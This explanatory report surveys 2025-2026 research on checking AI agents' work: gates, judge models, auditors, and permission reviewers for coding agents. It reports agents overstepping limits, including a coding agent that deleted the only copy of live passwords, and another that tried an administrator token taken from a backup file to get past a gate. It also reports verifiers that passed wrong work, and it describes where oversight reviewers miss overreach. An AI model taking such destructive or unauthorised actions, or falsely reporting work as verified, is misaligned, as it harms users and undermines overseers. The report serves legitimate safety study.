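The pilot version checked single steps and final answers, but not how the steps fitted together. It used Llama 3.1 8B to answer 10 questions, each requiring four linked facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. Without gates, the agent answered none of them. In half of its runs, it reached a 12-step limit without giving a final answer. The other runs had no step limit, and the agent repeated the same tool call until the provider cut it off. With gates, it answered eight questions correctly and abstained on the other two.

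The ten runs were five questions asked twice, and at temperature zero the gated agent's second pass repeated its first exactly. The sample is effectively five questions, and the comparison is four out of five against none.

The gated agent also had loop limits that the plain one lacked. One of them blocked repeats of the same tool call, which might have stopped the endless repetition even if nothing had checked the answers. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects and plan to test them individually. No run in the pilot delivered a wrong final answer, so the results concern whether an agent stops properly and provide no evidence about catching confident mistakes.

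Gates made eight of the nine corrections across the pilot. A correction is a rejection that led to a different answer, which the system then accepted. The comparison favours the gates because only one configuration had judges, the judges read only what the gates had already passed, and they used the same small model as the agent. The rate of correction was the same for both, at eight of 24 rejections for gates and one of three for judges.

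Adding a planner, which split each question into steps in advance, cut the gated agent's score from 8 of 10 to 1 of 10. For one question, the agent had to name the son of a navigator who had explored the east coast of a particular continent. The planned agent named the wrong navigator in its second step. Its third step was to find who had explored the east coast of the "region" found in the second, but the second had returned a person. The agent answered James Cook. Every result passed every gate because it was non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved paragraph. A rule comparing what one step returns with what the next one needs could have caught the mismatch, but the pilot had no such rule.

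In the judges' one correction, a judge rejected an answer that all seven answer gates had accepted, though it consisted only of a placeholder. Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line gate to catch such answers. They suggest running a judge during development, writing gates for the mistakes it keeps finding, and reserving judges in production for questions of meaning.

### Who writes the rules?

Someone has to decide what a gate should require, and many organisations have never written down their requirements precisely enough for a gate to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Typical instructions told the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

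They then examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Code can apply such rules before an agent acts as well as to finished work. An average business could probably enforce less than 74% of its requirements with code, because two of the three sets in the study came from the few benchmarks with precise rules. The team had language models write the third set.

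The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule, for example, forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong, She and colleagues point out that a developer could make this enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is clear, but a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for this" would not be offered any.

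Many rules mix conditions of both kinds. Checking whether the shop shipped an order within three days only requires comparing two dates, but deciding whether it gave the customer a reasonable explanation takes judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines how well models sort such conditions and reports that they err in opposite directions, with some missing more violations and others running up higher bills by sending simple checks to a judge. If errors are independent, a model that sorts each condition correctly 95% of the time will sort all the conditions in a ten-condition rule correctly only about 60% of the time.

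Agents can also write the checking programs themselves. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write checkers for 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing records or fixing code. For each task, the agent received the instructions and environment needed to solve it, and wrote a program meant to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The team ran each program on hidden test cases, 4,993 in all, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

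Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones, so detection rate alone would overstate how well they audit. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the main comparison, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

The averages combine programs that behave very differently. In four further sets written by GPT-6 Astra, between 123 and 135 of the 222 programs in each set accepted every valid solution. Another 68–75 rejected every test case, valid or not, and produced more than 93% of all the false rejections. Running one of these programs on a single solution known to be correct would reveal the fault.

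In a task about a customer closing a credit card, the agent wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless one that looks up past disputes. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that tool. The agent's own trial solution, which didn't use the tool, never passed either, but the agent submitted the program anyway.

Other agents tested more thoroughly and still missed the problem. One, working on the web framework Django, wrote a program that rejected any change to files with a certain name, though the task allowed such changes. The agent's trial solution edited a different file and passed, so it didn't expose the error. An agent's trial solution tends to rest on the same assumption as its rule, much as a model that solves a problem twice tends to repeat its mistake. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common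 each kind of failure is.

Rules written by a model can also be too loose. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, which are logical statements of which outputs are correct. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the answer is 1, counting positions from zero. The most common specification, written in 8 of 30 attempts, accepted the right answer but also accepted −1 for every list, so a faulty program that returns −1 for this list would pass. Only 5 of the 30 specifications were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

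Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write each specification twice, in two artificial languages designed so that the model can't carry the structure of one version over to the other. The system accepts a specification only if a program proves that the two versions mean the same thing. On the harder of two benchmarks, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative method.

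Human-built checkers have similar faults. Before testing any model, Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their 267 tasks because the published benchmarks' checkers or answer keys were defective. In 35 of those tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passes. Gurram found that in 360 of 945 tasks, the sequence of tool calls stored as the correct answer contradicted the question. An auditor built on those answer keys would have rejected correct work.

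## Why does an auditor sometimes endorse the error it should catch?

An auditor often reads what other agents have written about the work instead of the records behind it. The refund auditor might receive only the refund agent's note that the blender arrived broken and the customer is owed $80. If the note is wrong but consistent, even a careful auditor may approve the refund. Giving the auditor the records as well may not help if it trusts the note more. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured how much this matters by keeping the auditor the same and changing what it read.

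### One planted fault in a chain of six agents

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying raw materials, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, and intake at a distributor and then at a shop. At each step, one agent read the paperwork so far and filed a report. In the faulty cases, Arslan planted a single defect at one of the first five steps, either a number that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document.

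Each report recorded whether the agent raised an alarm, what kind of problem it suspected, its evidence, and the step where it thought the problem began. The agents never saw one another's reports. A different model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as an outside auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. This task differs from accepting or rejecting work, but both require checking an agent's claim against the evidence.

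Arslan ran the chain with two models as the agents and sorted the cases by whether any agent had named the true step.

| Model behind the six agents | Did any agent name the true step? | Auditor correct, reading reports | Auditor correct, reading raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 69.1% |

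The first row covers 59.5% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases, and the auditor was right in only 4.1% of them. Guessing among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time, and always blaming the fifth step would have been right 31% of the time, so a simple lack of information can't explain the score. The auditor was following the agents, and in about 94% of these cases it blamed a step that at least one of them had proposed. The last row shows that the same habit can help. When one of the Claude agents was right, the auditor did better with those agents' reports than with the raw documents.

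### Deleting one clause

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so Arslan tested one difference by deleting only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from every report, leaving the alarm and the written evidence in place. Where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the true step, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. The auditor now blamed one of the agents' proposed steps in only 3.4% of these cases. Its accuracy was still below the 60.3% it reached with the raw documents, so the clause accounted for only part of the gap.

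Where an agent had named the true step, the same deletion cut accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Whether to remove the clause therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. If *w* is the share of cases in which no agent names the true step, the overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = w\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the changes in each kind of case. For the GPT-4.1 Mini agents they are +41.2 and −14.7 percentage points (from unrounded figures).

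Suppose a company's agents miss the true step in 40% of cases. Deleting the clause would then raise the auditor's accuracy by about 7.7 points (0.4 × 41.2 − 0.6 × 14.7). The gain shrinks as the agents improve and reaches zero when they miss the true step in about 26% of cases. Below that rate, the auditor would be more accurate with the clause left in.

The Claude agents were close to their break-even point. They missed the true step in 27% of cases. At that rate the formula gives a gain of 0.7 points, and overall accuracy rose by 0.3, from 63.2% to 63.5%. The formula fits the GPT-4.1 Mini agents less well. It gives a gain of about 18.6 points, but the reported overall accuracy rose by 9.5, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figures may cover a somewhat different set of cases.

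A company could estimate *w* from past faults of known origin, but it would also need to measure the two changes for its own auditor. Arslan suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so the controller can withhold the conclusions from the auditor but still show them to others. Reviewing in a fresh context doesn't withhold the conclusions by itself, because a new session removes the generator's conversation but not an opinion written into the report.

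### How well the result holds up

Arslan designed the experiment to test something else, the registered hypothesis that agents would raise fewer alarms when told that everyone shared responsibility for raising them, and that this effect would grow as more companies shared the chain. After 345,600 requests to each model, the data did not support this hypothesis. Arslan had also planned to compare reports with raw documents, but only descriptively, and added the split by whether the agents were right and the deletion of the clause as exploratory work.

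Arslan repeated the deletion under two procedures fixed in advance, because exploratory results are more likely to be flukes. One used stronger auditors, and the other moved the test to a software delivery chain in which each vendor handled one step, such as building, testing or security scanning. The table shows the auditor's accuracy when no agent had named the true step.

| Auditor and setting | Agents | With the clause | Without it |
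|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, supply chain | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5, supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, supply chain | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, software | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, software | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

All six improvements are statistically significant. A stronger model didn't reliably solve the problem. With the clause removed, GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Qwen model on the GPT-4.1 Mini cases (28.1% versus 45.2%).

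The harm from the deletion was less consistent. When the agents were right, the two stronger auditors lost 30.0 and 17.5 points on the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, but their losses on the Claude chains were too small to distinguish from zero. The deletion caused no measurable loss in the software setting, where the paperwork may have contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault without help.

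Arslan also checked other explanations for the gain. The auditor declined to answer less often after the deletion, so it didn't score better by skipping hard cases. Running both versions in a single shuffled batch gave nearly the same results, which means the gain didn't come from a change in the hosted model between test days.

The result may not apply widely because the agents' mistakes were unusually uniform. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step 95% of the time. But deleting the clause helped even more with contradictory numbers, where the agents had no such fixed answer. Both settings were simulations, and only one person checked a sample of the planted defects. In half of the missing-document cases in a follow-up sample, that person thought it was arguable whether the document mattered.

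### False alarms also spread

Arslan then gave the auditor chains with no defect and told it that "no defect" could be a correct answer. When none of the six agents had raised an alarm, the auditor blamed no step in 7,996 cases. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor wrongly blamed a step in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases and 62.6% of the Claude cases.

Arslan concludes that the auditor relays accusations more than it checks them. The false alarms support this well, but the 7,996 silent cases are weaker evidence because accusing nobody was the right answer there. Testing whether the auditor can find a fault that every agent has missed would require faulty chains with silent agents, which Arslan's comparison doesn't separate from the other faulty chains.

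The auditor's instructions also mattered. When an earlier prompt told the auditor that someone had introduced a defect, it reported one in 62% or 83% of the clean, silent cases, depending on the agents' model. It also did worse on real defects in the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, naming the right step 26.0% of the time instead of 38.2%. A shop that asks its auditor to "find the error in this refund" may therefore get more false alarms without catching more errors.

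### Evidence that nobody acted on

In Arslan's experiment, the misleading opinion was a single clause in a report. In longer tasks, a mistake can enter the plan early, and several agents may repeat it before anyone checks the result. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced such mistakes through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and for anything in the record that contradicted that error.

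The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), an agent had the evidence and didn't act on it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

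The 88% figure covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general. If an agent notices a contradiction and fixes the error, the run will often succeed and never enter the sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists ignored corrections and premature agreement among the causes of wrong answers, but it also covers only failed runs.

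A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run and filling in 38 fields. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often people would agree with these annotations, but they did compare Claude's choice of first error with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs. The labels differ slightly in meaning, since a decisive mistake may follow from an earlier one, but the comparison still gives only moderate support for the annotations. A contradiction may also be easier to spot in a run already known to have failed than it was for an agent in the middle of the task.

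Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they didn't rerun any of them with such a reviewer. Arslan's auditor had the agents' written observations and still followed their conclusions, so 74% is better treated as an upper limit on the share of errors a real reviewer would catch.

### What "incorrect verification" covers

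Researchers often classify failures like these with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the taxonomy, which the team built by studying seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six human annotators. One of its 14 failure types is "incorrect verification", in which the system checks a wrong result and passes it. This type made up 9.1% of the failures they labelled. Missing or incomplete checks fall under a separate type.

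Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers checked only superficially. They improved one system's task success by 15.6% by adding a check of the task's overall objective, but they warn that a verifier cannot prevent every failure.

The annotator in the study of 95 runs assigned the same label to 44 of them, or 46%. MAST's 9.1% is a share of all labels, not of runs. Runs in the 95-run study averaged 2.9 labels each, so the comparable figure is about 16%.

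These 44 failures began in different ways. In 16 runs an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in another 16 an agent invented a fact or a result. Six involved a garbled handoff between agents, four a misread observation and two a faulty task description. Each kind calls for a different check, and an instruction to "verify more carefully" doesn't give the auditor the information it needs. To catch an invented order number, the refund auditor needs the order database. To catch a garbled handoff, it needs the customer's original message, because a refund can match the task the agent received and still not be what the customer asked for.

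*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also used MAST, on single agents that investigated computer outages. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones more than any other type of failure. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the gap exists almost by definition, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has usually confirmed it first.

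Jha and colleagues also differed from Wang and colleagues in finding that agents seldom ignored relevant data they had retrieved, and more often never retrieved it. The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An outage produces masses of logs, and an agent has to decide which to open, whereas the runs Wang and colleagues studied were mostly questions that needed only a few sources. An auditor has to search for new evidence about an outage, but rereading the existing record might be enough for those questions.

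### Verifiers that fail through their own error handling

An auditor's verdict can also be meaningless because of how the controller handles errors. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a team of agents to work on an open problem about communication over a faulty channel. The problem is to find what share of a conversation an adversary can erase before one party can no longer recover the other's message. The agents wrote informal proofs that no program could check, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them instead. A proof passed only if all three approved it.

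If a verifier crashed or returned output the controller couldn't read, the controller recorded a rejection. This rule keeps a technical fault from letting a bad proof through, but it can also reject a good one. Over three runs that took 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve proofs reached the verifiers and none passed. In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude verifier had returned an error or unreadable output, which made approval impossible whatever the proof contained. The stored results looked exactly like real rejections, so nobody watching the system would have noticed.

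Xu and colleagues recommend recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator when a verifier abstains. The refund shop needs the same distinction. Without it, a broken connection to the auditor could hold up every refund and look like a wave of fraud in the records.

The working verifiers sometimes disagreed. Gemini approved three proofs offered as solutions to the problem, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined the proofs, so nobody has confirmed that they were wrong, but the problem was still open when the team published.

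The system also turned corrections into apparent facts. It kept a library of small proven results, called lemmas, for later agents to use, and drew them from both the proofs and the verifiers' critiques. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from critiques of rejected proofs. In one critique, a verifier had worked out the consequences of a faulty argument to show that the argument failed. The system stored the result without recording that it was part of a refutation. About 12% of the library's answers to later agents cited at least one such lemma. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this led to more mistakes, but an agent that reads one of these lemmas can't tell that it came from a correction.

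### Evidence the generator did not write

One remedy is to make the verifier collect its own evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes "record" evidence, which comes from the log of what the agent did, from "world" evidence, which comes from inspecting or running what the agent delivered. For a refund, the agent's logged search result would be record evidence, and a new search of the order database would be world evidence.

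The system splits verification among six language-model roles. One writes the requirements from the task description alone, without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't lower the standard it has to meet. Others propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program computes the verdict, and it won't pass a final result if all the evidence comes from the log.

Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the new system with a verifier that only reads and scores the log, using the same model for both. For each command-line task from Terminal-Bench, both had to pick the best of five attempts. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the new system picked a successful one 30 times and the log reader 24 times. The new system took tens of minutes per attempt to collect evidence, while the log reader took seconds per comparison, so the gain may partly come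 from the extra computation.

In one task, an agent had to write a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The program passed the official tests, which checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer was wrong. The agent's log already showed a similar failure in a late stress test, but the agent had left the faulty code in place.

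The system still made the kind of mistake it was designed to prevent. In a second task, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. The agent ranked them wrongly, but the verifier passed the work because the delivered document matched the ranking in the agent's log. With a stronger model in all six roles, the system claimed only that the log contained this ranking and gave the result a partial verdict instead of a pass.

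In a task that involved recovering a damaged database, both models, including the stronger one, approved a wrong result because they checked it against the database that the agent had repaired. This counted as world evidence under the system's definition because the verifier had inspected real files, but the agent had written those files. An auditor that looks up a refund in the order record makes the same mistake if the refund agent was able to edit the record first. An independent check needs evidence from a source that the generator couldn't change.

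Agents also seldom check one another's claims unless made to. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent accepted website text quoted by another and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

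These agents weren't auditors, and many couldn't reach the other side's private files, so part of the result comes from the set-up. Automated tagging did much of the classification and may have missed some checks. Still, checks happened only where the surrounding system enforced them, for example with a program that compared two results and reported any difference. At the refund shop, the controller could attach the order record and the customer's original message to every case, so the auditor wouldn't have to decide whether to look them up.

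## Do auditors prevent unsafe actions before they are carried out?

To prevent an unsafe file deletion or payment, an auditor has to reach its verdict before the action runs. It has more time to check a written answer, which does no harm until someone relies on it. Checks on actions also have to be quick, since an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session. The auditor must also determine whether the user authorised the action, because a deletion that one user wanted can cause serious harm to another.

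Undoing damage afterwards is a weak substitute for preventing it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested YoloFS, a system that lets each command run, shows the agent what changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. On 682 programming tasks that contained a trap, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no safeguards, a difference that could be chance. Some harm also cannot be undone, such as when a command sends a password to another computer.

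### One file deletion, step by step

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a folder of five files and casually asked them to tidy it up. Two of the files were junk, but another, .env.old, held the only copy of the passwords for a live service. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files.

No reviewer was active in that experiment. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Going by Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the deletion would then go through four steps:

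1. The agent proposes a shell command that deletes the files. Edits to files inside the project skip the review, but shell commands like this one don't.
2. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and answers with a single word. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons before it decides.
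4. An approved command runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a person.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. This prevents the agent from persuading it to reach a bad verdict, much as deleting one clause stopped the other agents' opinions from influencing Arslan's auditor. But the reviewer would also see a request to tidy up and a command naming .env.old without knowing what the file contains or whether another copy exists.

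OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would normally carry out the same deletion without review. It works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change files freely. Its reviewer, a separate agent, judges only requests to act outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

### How much do clear instructions help?

Unguarded agents fairly often take unauthorised actions. In *SNARE* (2026), a test of four coding agents with five models, they did so on 19.51% of harmless tasks. Clear instructions take fewer resources than a reviewer, so a reviewer should be judged by whether it improves on an agent that already has them.

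Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of Qu and colleagues' scenarios when it received an ordinary request, and in none when the request also stated what it was allowed to do. The rate also depended on the agent's design. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while the three more permissive agents overstepped in 5.4–27.7%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same with automatic reviewers switched on. The team gave 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. With the original requests, Claude Code made changes outside the permitted scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the team added a statement of that scope, the agents proposed no such changes in 384 reruns,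 so the reviewers had none to catch.

Those statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they covered exactly the limits that mattered. A general instruction to be careful gives an agent much less information, and the main comparisons for the guards described below don't include an agent with such an instruction.

Agents can also ignore instructions, but a gate still applies when they do. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents with a neutral instructions file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. An enforced gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, but the gate denied it seven times. The agent then reported the block openly. Crossings were too rare to compare instructions and gates firmly.

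### Rules and guard agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules that a program enforces before an action runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent tries to make a bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, waits for the user to confirm. A similar rule could stop any command that deletes a file whose name starts with ".env".

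On a simulated household robot, the rules cut hazardous actions to zero in all ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the team wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the program enforces its rules, but not that anyone could write rules for every hazard in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught about 71% of the robot's hazards.

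The rules also raised false alarms. They flagged 333 of the 422 programs that a coding agent tried to run, and the team judged 58 of the 333 harmless after reading them.

A guard agent can work from a policy in ordinary language. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes one that turns a safety request, such as a limit on who may open which medical records, into code that checks another agent's actions. Its accuracy was above 98% on a medical test and above 83% on a web test. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes one that extracts rules from whole policy documents, sorts them by type of action, and checks each action against only the relevant ones.

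Chen, Kang and Li compared the two against a single prompt that gave GPT-4o the policy and asked for a verdict. People had checked the reference labels for the recorded runs. The last column gives the average share of completed tasks that followed the policy in live use on six websites.

| Guard | Accuracy on recorded runs | Safe runs flagged | Time per case | Policy kept in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
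| None | – | – | – | 45% |
| Single prompt | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 s | 48% |
| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 59–62 s | 54% |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 s | 64% |

ShieldAgent judged nine in ten recorded runs correctly, but agents still broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed under its supervision. Part of the gap may arise because the guard only has to give a verdict on a recorded run, whereas in a live run the agent must also act on the guard's objection. These results are dated because they used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

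### Running the command first

A guard that reads only the text of a command may not be able to predict what the command will do. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues give an example in which the command deletes the source code and its entire history.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A program records the files that changed, any passwords the command read and any attempted network connections. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the program restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

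The test set built for Caper includes 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false alarm.

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
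| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer was the same model in the last three rows. When it had only text, it prevented most of the harm by blocking most of what it reviewed. It could tell the two versions apart when it observed the effects.

In one task, the user asked the agent to publish a project by running a supplied tool, which also overwrote a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the overwritten file, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then published the project by copying the files itself.

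These tasks suit Caper because its team designed them around harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. The gain was smaller but still large on the 682 tasks from the opening comparison, which come from another group's benchmark, SABER. Caper reduced harm there from 19.7% to 6.7%, while six existing systems left it between 14.8% and 21.2%. The 14.8% was for auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's own. About 40% of the SABER tasks involve misleading instructions planted by an attacker, so these rates don't describe ordinary mistakes alone. Fixed rules and a language-model judge graded the outcomes.

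Caper's approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as the text-only reviewer's, but the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6% because more runs ended with the agent declining or asking the user. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the refund shop could use it to test a change to its files but not a real payment.

### What the developers' own reviewers miss

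Automatic review is now routine. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan as of November 2026. One reason is that people had stopped reading the permission requests. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, slipping one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Even so, a reviewer doesn't have to catch many dangerous commands to do better than people who click "approve" out of habit.

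The developers report low error rates, but the rates are much higher in independent tests on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these tests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues later used the same 128 tasks.

| Test | Reviewer | Overreach approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
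| OpenAI, synthetic overreach and real requests | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| The same | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| The same | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

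The independent tests consist almost entirely of such cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves. Only the user's own files were in scope, according to the benchmark's answer key. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang, Zhou and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer can still block such an action until the user clarifies the request.

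On these tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones. The figures were 7% and 10% for Codex, and 20% and 31% for Qwen Code. The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant for any of the three, so the reviewers may have done no better than random blocking.

Stronger models from the same companies didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to complete any of the 197 second-stage reviews. Claude Code blocks any action that lacks a verdict, which is the only reason its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. The same rule raised false alarms on 224 authorised actions in another test from 23 to 134.

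Stating the permitted scope worked much better. On the same recorded actions, the three reviewers then approved 8–26% of the overreach that depended on previously unstated limits, and blocked only 2–3% of authorised actions. Earlier tool results also became useful. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, so a reviewer told that the user may cancel only their own jobs still needs to look up the owner. In a separate comparison across nine models, adding tool results cut the share of wrongly approved cancellations from 60% to 4% once the scope was clear. Without a stated scope, tool results didn't reduce misses overall, which may partly explain why Anthropic saw no benefit from including them.

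Stating the scope clearly didn't remove every error. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it often mentioned that the action was small or reversible. The controller could prevent these approvals by blocking any action that lacks authorisation, whatever its risk.

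Some actions never reach a reviewer. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the changes in their test were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Counting these, 81.0% of out-of-scope changes went ahead. In an example from OpenAI, Codex took 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside its sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer way in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three. OpenAI cautions that this reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

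The results also depend on who graded them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed list of permitted targets for each task, so their grading was independent of the language-model reviewer. Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model that Anthropic doesn't name graded these sessions. If it makes the same mistakes as the reviewer, it would miss some of the harm that the reviewer let through. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

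### Reviewing unsafe text

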